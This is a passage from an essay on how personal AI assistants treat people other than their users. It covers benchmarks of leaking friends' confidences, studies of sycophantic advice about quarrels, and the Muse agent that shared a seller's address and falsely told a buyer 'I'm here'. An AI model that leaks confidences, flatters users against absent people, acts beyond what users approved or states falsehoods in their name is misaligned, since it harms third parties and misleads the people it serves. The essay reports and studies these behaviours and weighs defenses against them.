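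The test by Hussain and colleagues is the one that focuses on contacts. It has 97 scenarios in which information about one person also exposes others, such as group photos, shared calendars and chats. In more than 90% of cases, six of the eight open-weight models recognized that the information belonged to several people. They scored lower, between 54% and 80%, at identifying the other people involved. The two largest Qwen models correctly judged the sharing improper in 91% to 96% of cases. However, the sharing was improper in every scenario, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

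These models were also answering questions rather than writing messages. None of these tests gives a good estimate of how often a current assistant would tell Tom about Ines.

### One slip in a hundred messages

A low error rate can still make a leak likely over time. If an assistant has a chance $p$ of disclosing something improper in each message, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one improper disclosure in $n$ messages is

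$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, the chance over 100 messages is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. It passes 50% at the 35th message. To keep it below 5% over 100 messages, the provider would have to reduce $p$ to about 0.05%, or one message in 2,000.

Real mistakes aren't fully independent. In an extreme case, 2% of assistants leak in every message and the rest never do. The average rate is still 2% per message, but any one user has only a 2% chance of ever having a leak.

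In CIMemories, when GPT-5 wrote each message once, it had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the latter figure rose to 25.1%. It would have been about 40% if every fact had had the same independent chance of leaking in each round, so some facts were more prone to leak than others. But GPT-5 also leaked different facts when it ran the same prompt again, so one run without a leak isn't good evidence that a secret is safe.

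Ines's risk depends on how many messages the assistant writes while it can see her diagnosis. If it can see the diagnosis for only 10 of Ruth's 100 messages, at 2% per message the chance that the diagnosis is disclosed is at most 18%.

### Giving the assistant less to repeat

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, designed an assistant that limits what its model can see. It works in four steps:

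1. The user states the task before the assistant talks to anyone else.
2. One model goes through the user's data and picks out what is proper to share for that task.
3. A second model, which talks to the outside party, receives only those items.
4. If the outside party tries to change the task, the assistant goes back to the user.

They tested this on invented users with 26 facts each, such as a phone number or a medication, so the person being protected was the user. With Google's Gemini Ultra, the design raised the share of private facts withheld from 94% to 97%, but lowered the share of suitable facts provided from 99% to 89%. When the outside party used a trick, such as claiming to need the data to save the Earth from aliens, an ordinary agent withheld only 45% of the private facts, while the new design still withheld 97%.

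The same design could help Ines, because a model can't repeat a diagnosis that it never receives. But a chat is harder to sort than 26 labeled facts. Ines might say in one sentence that she is ill, what she has, and that she can do next Friday, so the first model would have to rewrite the sentence rather than keep or drop it. Ruth's task also includes explaining why dinner is off, so a model that filters only for relevance may keep the diagnosis. It also has to account for the terms on which Ines shared it.

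### Checking a message before it goes out

A provider can have a second model inspect each draft. Goel and Gurevych tried this with three agents, having the second model delete anything that seemed improper. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share with all the necessary information in the output fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The second model had no information about what the task required, so it also deleted necessary details.

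Results were better when the agent itself was told to name the recipient and list what information was appropriate for that recipient before writing anything. Leaks in attempted tasks fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of outputs that included everything needed rose from 63% to 86%.

Other researchers have had less success with instructions. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share only what was strictly necessary, it leaked less but also left out more of the information its messages needed. Thinking about the recipient may help a model choose what to say, whereas being told to share the minimum may just make its messages shorter. This is only a guess, because the two tests used different tasks. Ruzzetti and colleagues found that existing defenses gave only partial protection in group chats and made the replies less useful.

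What the check looks for also matters. Taraz and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that their final check before sending a message was usually for names. Some agents therefore avoided naming Bob but told the group that the "pairing" was the problem, which still identified him.

A better checker would take as input the task, the recipients and Ines's request for secrecy, and would assess what Karim and Tom could work out from the draft. This would require at least one more model run for each message.

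### Training on norms

Another approach is to train the model to make better decisions. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method called SelfCI and tests it on CIMemories with a small model, Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the original model had improperly revealed about 26% of the user's facts, and a version trained with an earlier method, CI-RL, had revealed about 21%. With SelfCI, the figure stayed below 5%. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that CI-RL also maintained task performance.

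CI-RL rewards a model for including required words and leaving out forbidden ones. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) object in *PrivacyAlign* that such word lists leave out human judgment, which partly defines what counts as a violation. They collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on pairs of messages written by agents. The scenarios involve information about the sender, third parties, and several people at once, so they cover contacts too.

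During training, a judge model scores the agent's new attempts at a task using what people said about two sample messages for that task, including their reasons. Tamber and colleagues report that small open-weight models trained this way came closer to human norms. For an assistant like Ruth's, this approach is more promising than training on the user's secrets alone.

Later training can undo some of this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it bring up sensitive memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Ruth could cause the same problem in a personal fine-tune by rating detailed messages highly.

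### Asking the user

The assistant can also ask Ruth before it repeats something. Just asking "Send this?" may not help much, because she may be in a hurry and have forgotten what Ines said. It would be better to show her a draft that leaves out the diagnosis and remind her that Ines asked her to keep it private.

Each question takes some of Ruth's attention, and if the assistant asks about all 100 messages, she will probably stop reading the questions. Suppose it asks only about the riskiest few, which include four-fifths of the messages that would have disclosed something improper, and Ruth corrects every one. The rate of improper disclosure falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one in 100 messages falls from 87% to about 33%. These figures are invented, and real users will miss some mistakes. Bagdasarian and colleagues also used invented users, so their results don't show how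 well people answer such questions.

Ruth may read the reminder and still want to tell the group. Defenders of strong loyalty can fairly say that this is between her and Ines. They can also point out that Ruth could type the news herself in ten seconds, so the assistant's refusal would do little to protect Ines. The assistant could offer to ask Ines first, which would give Ines a say and make it easy for Ruth to do the right thing.

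Stricter rules would also block some legitimate requests. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) count mishandling third parties' confidences as one of six kinds of failure. They found that methods for reducing leaks generally increased over-refusal.

### When the norms are unclear

People often disagree about the norms. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, two people who judged the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked anything sensitive. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each fact from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very guarded to relaxed about privacy, and scored only the cases in which all three agreed. Their leak rates therefore cover only the clearest cases, and their averages imply that about 38% of cases were left out.

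In one scenario in *CIDER* (2026), someone tells a whole office on Slack that a coworker has celiac disease. Some people with the disease might be glad not to have to explain it before every lunch, while others might be mortified. When the assistant can't tell how the person would feel, silence is usually the safer default, because the news can still be shared later. But silence can also cause harm, for example if nobody tells a restaurant about a guest's diet.

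Norms also change, and assistants may help change them. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to disclose sensitive information after they saw other agents do it. If Ruth and her friends all bring assistants into the thread, one indiscreet assistant could make the others less careful.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity takes its norms from existing practice, which is awkward because enough oversharing might seem to make oversharing proper. She answers that established norms deserve the benefit of the doubt, but that people should also judge a practice by its effects on those involved and on the purposes of the setting. Friends confide in each other because they expect discretion, so a practice that destroys this expectation is bad for friendship however common it becomes. That seems right, but it requires a moral judgment that the five parameters the theory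 uses to describe information flows don't supply.

Some settings are too new to have norms. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, a personal agent that its builder added to real group chats. The other members treated Liv as a social presence, but the builder's server logged the conversation, and what they said in the group could enter Liv's memory for private chats. They had agreed to talk to Liv but had not agreed to let it process everything they said.

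If Liv is a recipient rather than a tool like the builder's phone, every message it reads has gone to someone outside the chat. The five parameters help describe this disagreement but don't resolve it. A cautious provider would treat the agent as a recipient and keep what it learns in one thread out of the others.

Confidentiality can also protect a wrongdoer. In the scenario that Taraz and colleagues designed, Alice and Carol each told a friend in confidence about harassment by Bob, and neither knew about the other. An agent that kept quiet protected its user's confidence but also helped keep the harassment from the manager. Even so, the agent probably shouldn't report Bob without asking Alice, who might face retaliation. It could tell her how to make a complaint and offer to help her write one.

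A wrongdoer may also ask for secrecy. Ines can fairly expect Ruth to keep quiet about her illness, but Tom could not fairly expect the same if he sent Ruth threats and added "keep this between us". An assistant that applied the five parameters mechanically might treat the two requests alike.

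## Advising the user about disputes with other people

An assistant can harm someone other than its user without contacting them or repeating anything they said. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her friend Tom and asks her assistant who was in the wrong. Going only by her account, it tells her that she behaved well. She doesn't apologize, and Tom loses a friend. He can't correct her account because he doesn't know she asked.

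Sycophancy, the term researchers use for excessive agreement or flattery, can be hard to notice in advice about a quarrel. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The model didn't tell the user they were right, and its reply sounds like something a therapist might write, but it leaves out how the girlfriend might feel about two years of lies.

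### What flattery does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026; preprint October 2025) measured how common AI sycophancy is and how it affects people.

Researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as faking a signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". On the forum, people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether the poster was at fault. The researchers picked posts where the vote went against the poster.

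The models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the gap was 48 points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters, all of whom the crowd had blamed, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The figures for advice and harmful acts exclude the many replies that took no clear position. On the advice questions, a typical model took a clear position only 885 times.

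The researchers then ran three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes where commenters had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's actions. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot about a real dispute from their own past. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them.

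| Effect of flattery, compared with criticism | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The researchers also analyzed messages that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who got criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery. Even so, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a warm, human-sounding tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed either result in the table. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may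 help explain the main effect.

These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, without a neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the flattery and how much from the disapproval. (The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the critical chatbot may have made some people more eager to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The study also measured what people intended to do about the relationship, which may differ from what they later did.

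The comparison with human advice is also open to question. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

### Later experiments

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral group. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a group without one. People were more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small and seems to come largely from people feeling understood. It still matters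 to Tom, because a friend like Karim, who knows Tom, might have told Ruth she was being unfair.

Warnings don't seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real dispute, and some saw a banner warning them about sycophancy. The banner changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much the chatbot influenced them.

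Evidence from other kinds of decisions is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 decisions from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings. More flattery weakened this effect, but participants didn't prefer it. An adviser that gives useful information can evidently do some good even if it flatters. In a quarrel, though, the most useful information is often the other person's side, which the assistant may not have.

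### Telling both sides that they are right

A model that sides with a poster whom Reddit blamed may be flattering the poster, or it may just have different standards from Reddit's. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a role-swap test designed to distinguish these explanations. The test is part of a benchmark for four kinds of flattery: comforting the user, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, accepting the user's framing of the problem, and siding with whoever is asking. The role-swap test measures the last kind.

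The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the crowd had found the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They asked each model for a verdict on both versions. In one post, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother said "you know nothing". In the rewrite, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. GPT-4o found neither at fault, while Gemini blamed only the mother.

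For $N$ pairs, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(p_i)\,s(p_i')$$

Here $p_i$ is the original post, $p_i'$ is the rewritten one, and $s$ is 1 if the model clears the narrator and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only when the model clears the narrator in both posts. The average score was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15%, GPT-5 22%, and one small Llama model 68%.

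A low score doesn't prove that a model is fair, since a model that blamed every narrator would score zero. A high score can also exaggerate the problem. If GPT-4o left out a damning detail when it rewrote a story from the other side, "not wrong" might be a reasonable verdict on each version. But an assistant will often have to judge incomplete accounts in real life too, because Ruth and Tom would each leave out different things.

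ELEPHANT's measure of comfort has a different flaw. *FIGS* (2026) reports that the benchmark's scorers count warmth as flattery and pass deliberately cold replies. An assistant tuned to minimize those scores could become unpleasant without being any fairer to Tom.

Asking about "Ruth and Tom" instead of "me and Tom" may do little to make the answer more honest. When the researchers rewrote the quarrels in the third person, GPT-4o's role-swap score fell only from 40% to 35%, and a larger Llama model's rose from 67% to 68%.

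### Newer models and the apps people use

Most studies test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, rather than through the apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of ELEPHANT both ways on four newer models. Across the four measures combined, they found more flattery in three of the apps: 82% in the app against 64% through the API for ChatGPT-5.3, 64% against 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 57% against 47% for Gemini 3 Flash.

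On the role-swap test alone, ChatGPT cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in its app than through the API. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often in its app, in 43% of pairs compared with 82% through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese origins may partly explain this, but the same company makes the app and the API, so its origins alone can't explain the difference. Companies add their own instructions in their apps, which could change the results in either direction. A provider that wants to know how its assistant treats absent people therefore has to test the finished product.

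### What memory adds

Those tests used a fresh conversation for every question. A personal assistant may also have months of notes about its user.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who averaged 90 requests each. They then asked five models about ten disputes adapted from Reddit, in which other users had blamed the poster, and counted replies that didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. Without any background, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student based on their conversations, raised this by 45 percentage points. The profile added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 36%, and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, which started at 73%. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

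The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and that instruction may have mattered more than the facts in the profiles. Without it, the full conversations added only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. Some models also became more agreeable after long stretches of unrelated text, so a provider shouldn't assume that a memory is harmless because it is unrelated to the dispute.

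Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test at Meta. They gave 14 models 3,298 invented messages, each containing a claim by the user, and measured how often a model agreed when it should have pushed back. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect of the user's own profile shrank when a long conversation separated it from the message.

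In the same study, even without a profile, users who signaled that they didn't want disagreement got unwarranted agreement 34% of the time, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to disagreement. Ruth is likely to sound least open to it when she is angriest with Tom.

Her memory file may make this worse. She complains to her assistant about Tom after he annoys her but probably doesn't mention the evenings when he was good company, so the file can be biased against him even if everything in it is true. The assistant could leave such notes out when she asks who was at fault, or show her which ones it used, as Jain and colleagues suggest for memory in general. It could also write a second reply without using its memory of her and check whether the verdict changes.

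### Does training reward agreement?

The usual explanation for flattery is that raters like it and training rewards what raters like. Some support for this comes from data that Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined, in which 38% of the preferred answers to advice questions comforted the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreeable answers was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the preference varied greatly with who the raters were and what they were asked to do. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study their values, it lost slightly more often than it won.

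A provider can therefore reduce the pressure to flatter by choosing its raters and instructions carefully. That is harder with a personal fine-tune, where Ruth may be the only rater.

### The case for taking the user's side

After a quarrel, people often want support rather than a judge, and friends usually give it. Ruth may want the same from her assistant. It wasn't there when she and Tom fell out, and she has known him for years, so it is in a poor position to tell her that she misread him. She might reasonably feel insulted if it treated her account as suspect.

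The argument from support is right that comfort matters, but an assistant can comfort Ruth without endorsing what she did. In the experiment that varied tone, criticism worked about as well in a warm reply as in a neutral one. A provider may still worry about losing customers, because people rated the flattering replies higher.

The assistant's limited knowledge is a good reason for it to be as cautious about saying Ruth was right as about saying she was wrong. The role-swap test makes models choose, whereas an assistant can say what it doesn't know. It can also sometimes find out. If Ruth has given it access to her messages, it could reread the thread and tell her that Tom's remark was milder than she remembers, or worse.

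How far an assistant defers to Ruth's account should depend on which part is at issue. She knows how she felt and is usually the best source on what she saw, but she can only guess why Tom did what he did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write a grading guide for "user-centricity", and the guide rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". That seems harmless when Ruth is choosing a sofa, but a quarrel is Tom's situation too. The researchers trained a small model on this guide and 19 others, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and unwarranted agreement was about 3 points higher than with guides that rewarded the opposite values.

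Defenders of partisan advice are clearly right about some cases. If Ruth says that Tom has threatened her or keeps turning up at her door, the assistant should ask whether she is safe, and shouldn't encourage her to see his side or make up with him. An assistant that always urged people to repair their relationships would be dangerous to people in abusive ones. The assistant can also write Ruth a one-sided letter to a landlord if she asks for one, because she knows it's one-sided. But if she asks who was in the wrong and gets a one-sided answer, she may mistake it for a fair judgment.

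### One quarrel, three replies

Suppose Ruth moved a group dinner from Friday to Sunday at a day's notice because of work. Tom wrote in the group thread, "Must be nice when everyone else's evenings are free." Ruth then took him off the booking. She tells her assistant that he humiliated her in front of their friends, mentions in passing that he had booked a babysitter for Friday, and asks whether she was wrong.

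A flattering assistant might write: "You had a work emergency, and Tom chose to embarrass you instead of showing some understanding. Taking him off the booking was a healthy way to set a boundary." This reply treats Ruth's guess about Tom's motive as a fact and ignores the babysitter. It also makes an impulsive act sound principled, so she will find it harder to undo.

A scolding assistant might tell Ruth: "Yes, you were wrong. You cost Tom money and then punished him for complaining. Apologize and pay for the babysitter." The assistant takes Tom's interests seriously, but it doesn't know whether he had to pay the babysitter. It also ignores his dig at Ruth in front of their friends, and she may well close the app and leave him off the booking.

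A fair reply might be, "That remark would have stung, especially in front of everyone. But you did move the dinner at short notice when he had arranged a babysitter, and I think taking him off the booking went too far. I can't tell whether he meant to humiliate you or was just annoyed. You could write, 'Sorry about Friday, I should have checked with you first. I didn't like the dig in the group, though. Will you still come on Sunday?' If he often treats you like this, I'd like to know, because my advice might be different."

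The fair reply uses what Ruth said in Tom's favor and doesn't claim to know his motive. ELEPHANT might count the comfort it offers her about the remark as flattery, but the reply also tells her plainly that she went too far. Since people tend to take neutral replies as approval, a vague suggestion to consider both sides might have left her thinking she was right. Tom could read the reply and feel that it described him accurately, even if he disliked the word "dig".

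The assistant's judgment of a dispute should also stay the same if the other person asks. If Tom asked his own assistant about the same quarrel, a fair answer would be that the short notice was inconsiderate, that his remark was unkind, and that Ruth overreacted. His assistant might comfort him about the booking and suggest that he apologize for the remark, so the two replies would differ in emphasis but agree on who did what wrong.

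The advice helps Ruth too. She has a message she can send, which includes her own complaint, and a good chance of keeping her friend. She is free to ignore the advice.

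## Sending messages and acting in the user's name

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer turned up late at night. Grantham-Philips reported for the Associated Press in October that Muse then wrote to the buyer from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb wasn't there, and he didn't know anyone was coming.

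Robb had saved his address in his Marketplace profile and had chosen "always allow" when he first let Muse use the profile. He later learned that this choice allowed Muse to give out his address. He had thought Muse would still check with him before sharing it or accepting an offer.

The permission explains the wrong done to Robb. A stranger found out where he lived, and Muse closed a deal he never got to consider. It doesn't explain the wrong done to the buyer, who stood outside a stranger's house at night and was falsely told that Robb was home. No setting on Robb's account could have made that true. If Robb had approved the sale and the pickup and then gone out, he would have had little to complain about, but the message would have misled the buyer just as badly.

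### Which actions need approval

"Always allow" treated very different messages alike. A provider could instead set the default by what each message does to the people involved:

| Message in a sale | What can go wrong | Possible default |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's still available" | Little, and a correction is easy | Send |
| "I'll take $60" | The buyer may stop looking elsewhere | Send if the price is within the user's limits |
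| The user's home address | Nobody can make the buyer forget it | Ask every time |
| "I'm here" | The buyer acts on it at once | Ask, or admit to not knowing |

Price limits need enforcing too. For another item, Muse seemed to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum already set, and Meta acknowledged the error. Ordinary software could block any offer below the minimum, so that the limit didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

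With defaults like these, the assistant might need to ask the user only two or three questions during a sale that takes a dozen messages. Each question should include the draft, because Robb couldn't have known from "Allow Muse to reply?" that the reply contained his address. Permission for one sale could also end when the item is sold.

Robb would have spotted the mistake in "I'm here" immediately. But a user who wanted to keep a buyer waiting might have approved the message, so the assistant also needs its own rule against stating things it has no way of knowing.

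### The European disclosure rules

The next choice is whether to tell the recipient that an AI is writing. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

The transparency obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left Article 50 in force, as *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) explains. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the amendments for delaying rules instead of fixing the Act's problems. The only grace period under Article 50 covered machine-readable marks on the output of older systems and ended on 2 December, according to the European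 Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Muse will therefore have to comply from its first day in the EU, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission interprets the EU AI Act as covering AI agents, although Conventus Law points out that the Act never uses the word "agent". Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that manages correspondence, makes bookings or negotiates has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, the provider must build it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

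An AI label at the top of an email is acceptable. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant" on its own, which could refer to a person. The agent must also identify itself if someone asks what it is. These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### Does the duty cover a message to a friend?

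Suppose Ruth's assistant writes to Tom about Sunday's dinner. Ruth has no duty to tell him, because this part of Article 50 binds providers, and the Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. But the provider's duty remains, so the answer depends on how the message reaches Tom:

- Ruth asks for a draft, reads it properly and sends it. Tom is dealing with Ruth, and nobody has to mention the AI.
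- The assistant writes to Tom and answers his replies by itself. The provider must ensure that Tom knows.
- Ruth taps "send" without reading the draft. The Commission exempts text that a person has "properly reviewed" and sent, and warns providers not to use the mere possibility of review to avoid disclosure. Tom can argue that he should have been told, but a provider will have trouble knowing whether Ruth read anything.

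Article 50 also has a gap for assistants that people build at home. Open-source systems aren't exempt, but the Commission does exempt suppliers of components that aren't complete AI systems. If Ruth assembles an assistant from a downloaded model and free software, there may be no company that owes Tom a notice.

American state laws on AI disclosure mostly concern business. California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, forbids misleading people online into thinking a bot is human in order to deceive them into a purchase or sway their vote. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires members of regulated professions to do so unasked in high-risk dealings. Maine's 2025 law bars businesses from using chatbots that could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a human, unless the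 business gives clear notice.

None of these would require Ruth's assistant to identify itself to Tom. Even a sale like Robb's would not clearly fall under the Californian law, which requires an intent to deceive and defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated. Robb had no such intent, and he used the account himself.

### How people judge AI-written messages

Without a label, recipients have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a message, and they guess badly. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, were written by a person or an AI. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about what chance would produce.

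People who write every word themselves can be hurt when others wrongly suspect them of using AI. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy question by text. Some could click on suggested replies, which made up about 14% of the messages they sent. People rated partners who used more of these replies as more cooperative, but rated partners they suspected of using them as less cooperative. Suspicion wasn't assigned at random, so people may have suspected some partners because those partners seemed cold.

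In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Liu, Kang and Wei asked 208 adults to imagine writing to an old friend, Taylor, about burnout, a conflict at work or a birthday. All were told that Taylor had sent a thoughtful reply. Those told that AI had helped to revise it thought Taylor had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship, than those told that Taylor had edited it alone. People also disliked it when Taylor got help from another person, so they weren't objecting only to AI.

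*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a human had written them. Ratings of these supposedly human replies also fell when participants suspected that AI had helped.

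Disclosure reduces trust at work as well. In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who didn't, but they lost even more trust when somebody else exposed it. A user who hides the assistant therefore risks a greater loss of trust, and exposure becomes more likely with every message the assistant sends.

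Most of this research is about help with writing messages, and the senders are often imaginary. Tom might react more strongly if he learned that Ruth hadn't even seen the message.

### Apologies, condolences and thanks

For many messages, effort doesn't matter. Tom doesn't care who typed the address of the restaurant. But an apology is supposed to show him that Ruth has thought about what she did to him, and it can't do that if she hasn't.

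In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) tested apologies on about 1.5 million Uber riders after late trips. An apology alone did little to win back their business, one with a $5 coupon did better, and repeated apologies could do more harm than not apologizing. A personal apology differs from a company's, but Tom also has reason to discount one that took Ruth no effort.

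Suppose Ruth's assistant drafts an apology to Tom after their quarrel over the booking. If she reads it, accepts that he has a point and sends it, she has done the hardest part of apologizing, even if she didn't change a word. If the assistant sends it unprompted because it predicts that an apology will calm Tom down, he may forgive her for something she still thinks was right.

Condolences depend on attention to the person who died and to those grieving. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the need to care for one another. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. Students were offended, and the office apologized. The label was honest, but grieving students learned from it that the office had left a machine to console them.

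Thanks show that somebody noticed a favor. If Karim lends Ruth his car and a warm thank-you note arrives a minute after he hands over the keys, he may conclude only that her assistant saw the loan on her calendar. Similarly, once assistants send most birthday greetings, a greeting no longer shows that anyone remembered the birthday.

People have always had some help with personal messages. Secretaries send flowers, and shops sell cards with the verse already printed. But whoever buys a card has at least thought of the recipient and usually signs it. A good default would let the assistant remind Ruth that Tom's father has died, and perhaps find the story Tom once told her about him, but leave her to write and send the message. If she is recovering from surgery and has 80 get-well cards to answer, she might reasonably let the assistant send the thanks, with a line explaining why she didn't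 write them herself.

### The case against compulsory disclosure

A rule that every message written with AI must carry a label would hurt most the people who need the help. Someone with dyslexia, someone who can't use a keyboard, or an immigrant writing to a school in a new language may rely on an assistant for every email. Given the experiments, readers would probably think less of them for using AI, and the label could also reveal a disability they would rather not discuss.

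Ordinary writing help also makes such a rule hard to apply. Spelling checkers, autocomplete and translation all change what people write, and few people would want a message labelled because a comma was corrected. If nearly every message had a label, recipients would soon stop noticing the labels, even when they mattered.

These are strong objections to labeling *help*, but they are weaker when the assistant has sent something that its user never read. Tom then needs to know whether Ruth has seen his answer and whether he can rely on what the assistant promised in her name. A line such as "Sent by Ruth's AI assistant" would let him know this without revealing why she uses one. The Commission's approach already allows for ordinary help by exempting messages that people properly review and send themselves, and by treating translation and autocomplete tools as outside the duty.

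The stigma may also fade. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed Airbnb host profiles to 527 people. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles seemed AI-written when they thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. But they trusted hosts about as much when they thought AI had written every profile as when they thought people had.

The hardest case is a person who lets her assistant handle most of her correspondence alone because her disability makes reviewing each message exhausting. A label on every email would be a constant reminder that she relies on it. A single notice to each contact would be kinder, and the Commission accepts that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. That seems reasonable to ask of her so that her friends know when they are talking to software.

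### Reaching the person behind the assistant

Article 50 entitles Tom to know that he is dealing with an AI but doesn't give him a way to reach Ruth herself. A provider can add one. If Tom writes "can I talk to Ruth?", the assistant can stop answering, alert her and tell him that it has done so. Robb's buyer badly needed this, because a message from the account he was writing to had just said that Robb was there.

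Tom may also want to be sure the assistant really is Ruth's. A message from her usual account gives him some assurance, but one from an agent's own email address gives very little. A fraudster could easily write "I'm Ruth's AI assistant". The Commission suggests giving agents credentials that recipients can check, for example through the EU's digital identity wallets.

If Tom would rather not deal with the assistant, the provider could stop it from writing to him automatically but still let Ruth approve and send each message herself. This limit on opting out matters because a landlord shouldn't be able to escape a tenant's complaints by opting out of AI, and a user who can't type must still be able to reach people.

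### Taking back a mistake

A short delay before sending lets the user cancel a message if they are watching. Once the message is sent, deleting it isn't enough, because the recipient may already have acted on it and, without an explanation, has to guess which part was wrong.

A correction should go to everyone who received the mistaken message. Muse could have written to Robb's buyer, "This is Matt's AI agent. I said he was here, but I don't know where he is. Please don't wait while I try to reach him." It could have sent Robb an urgent alert at the same time.

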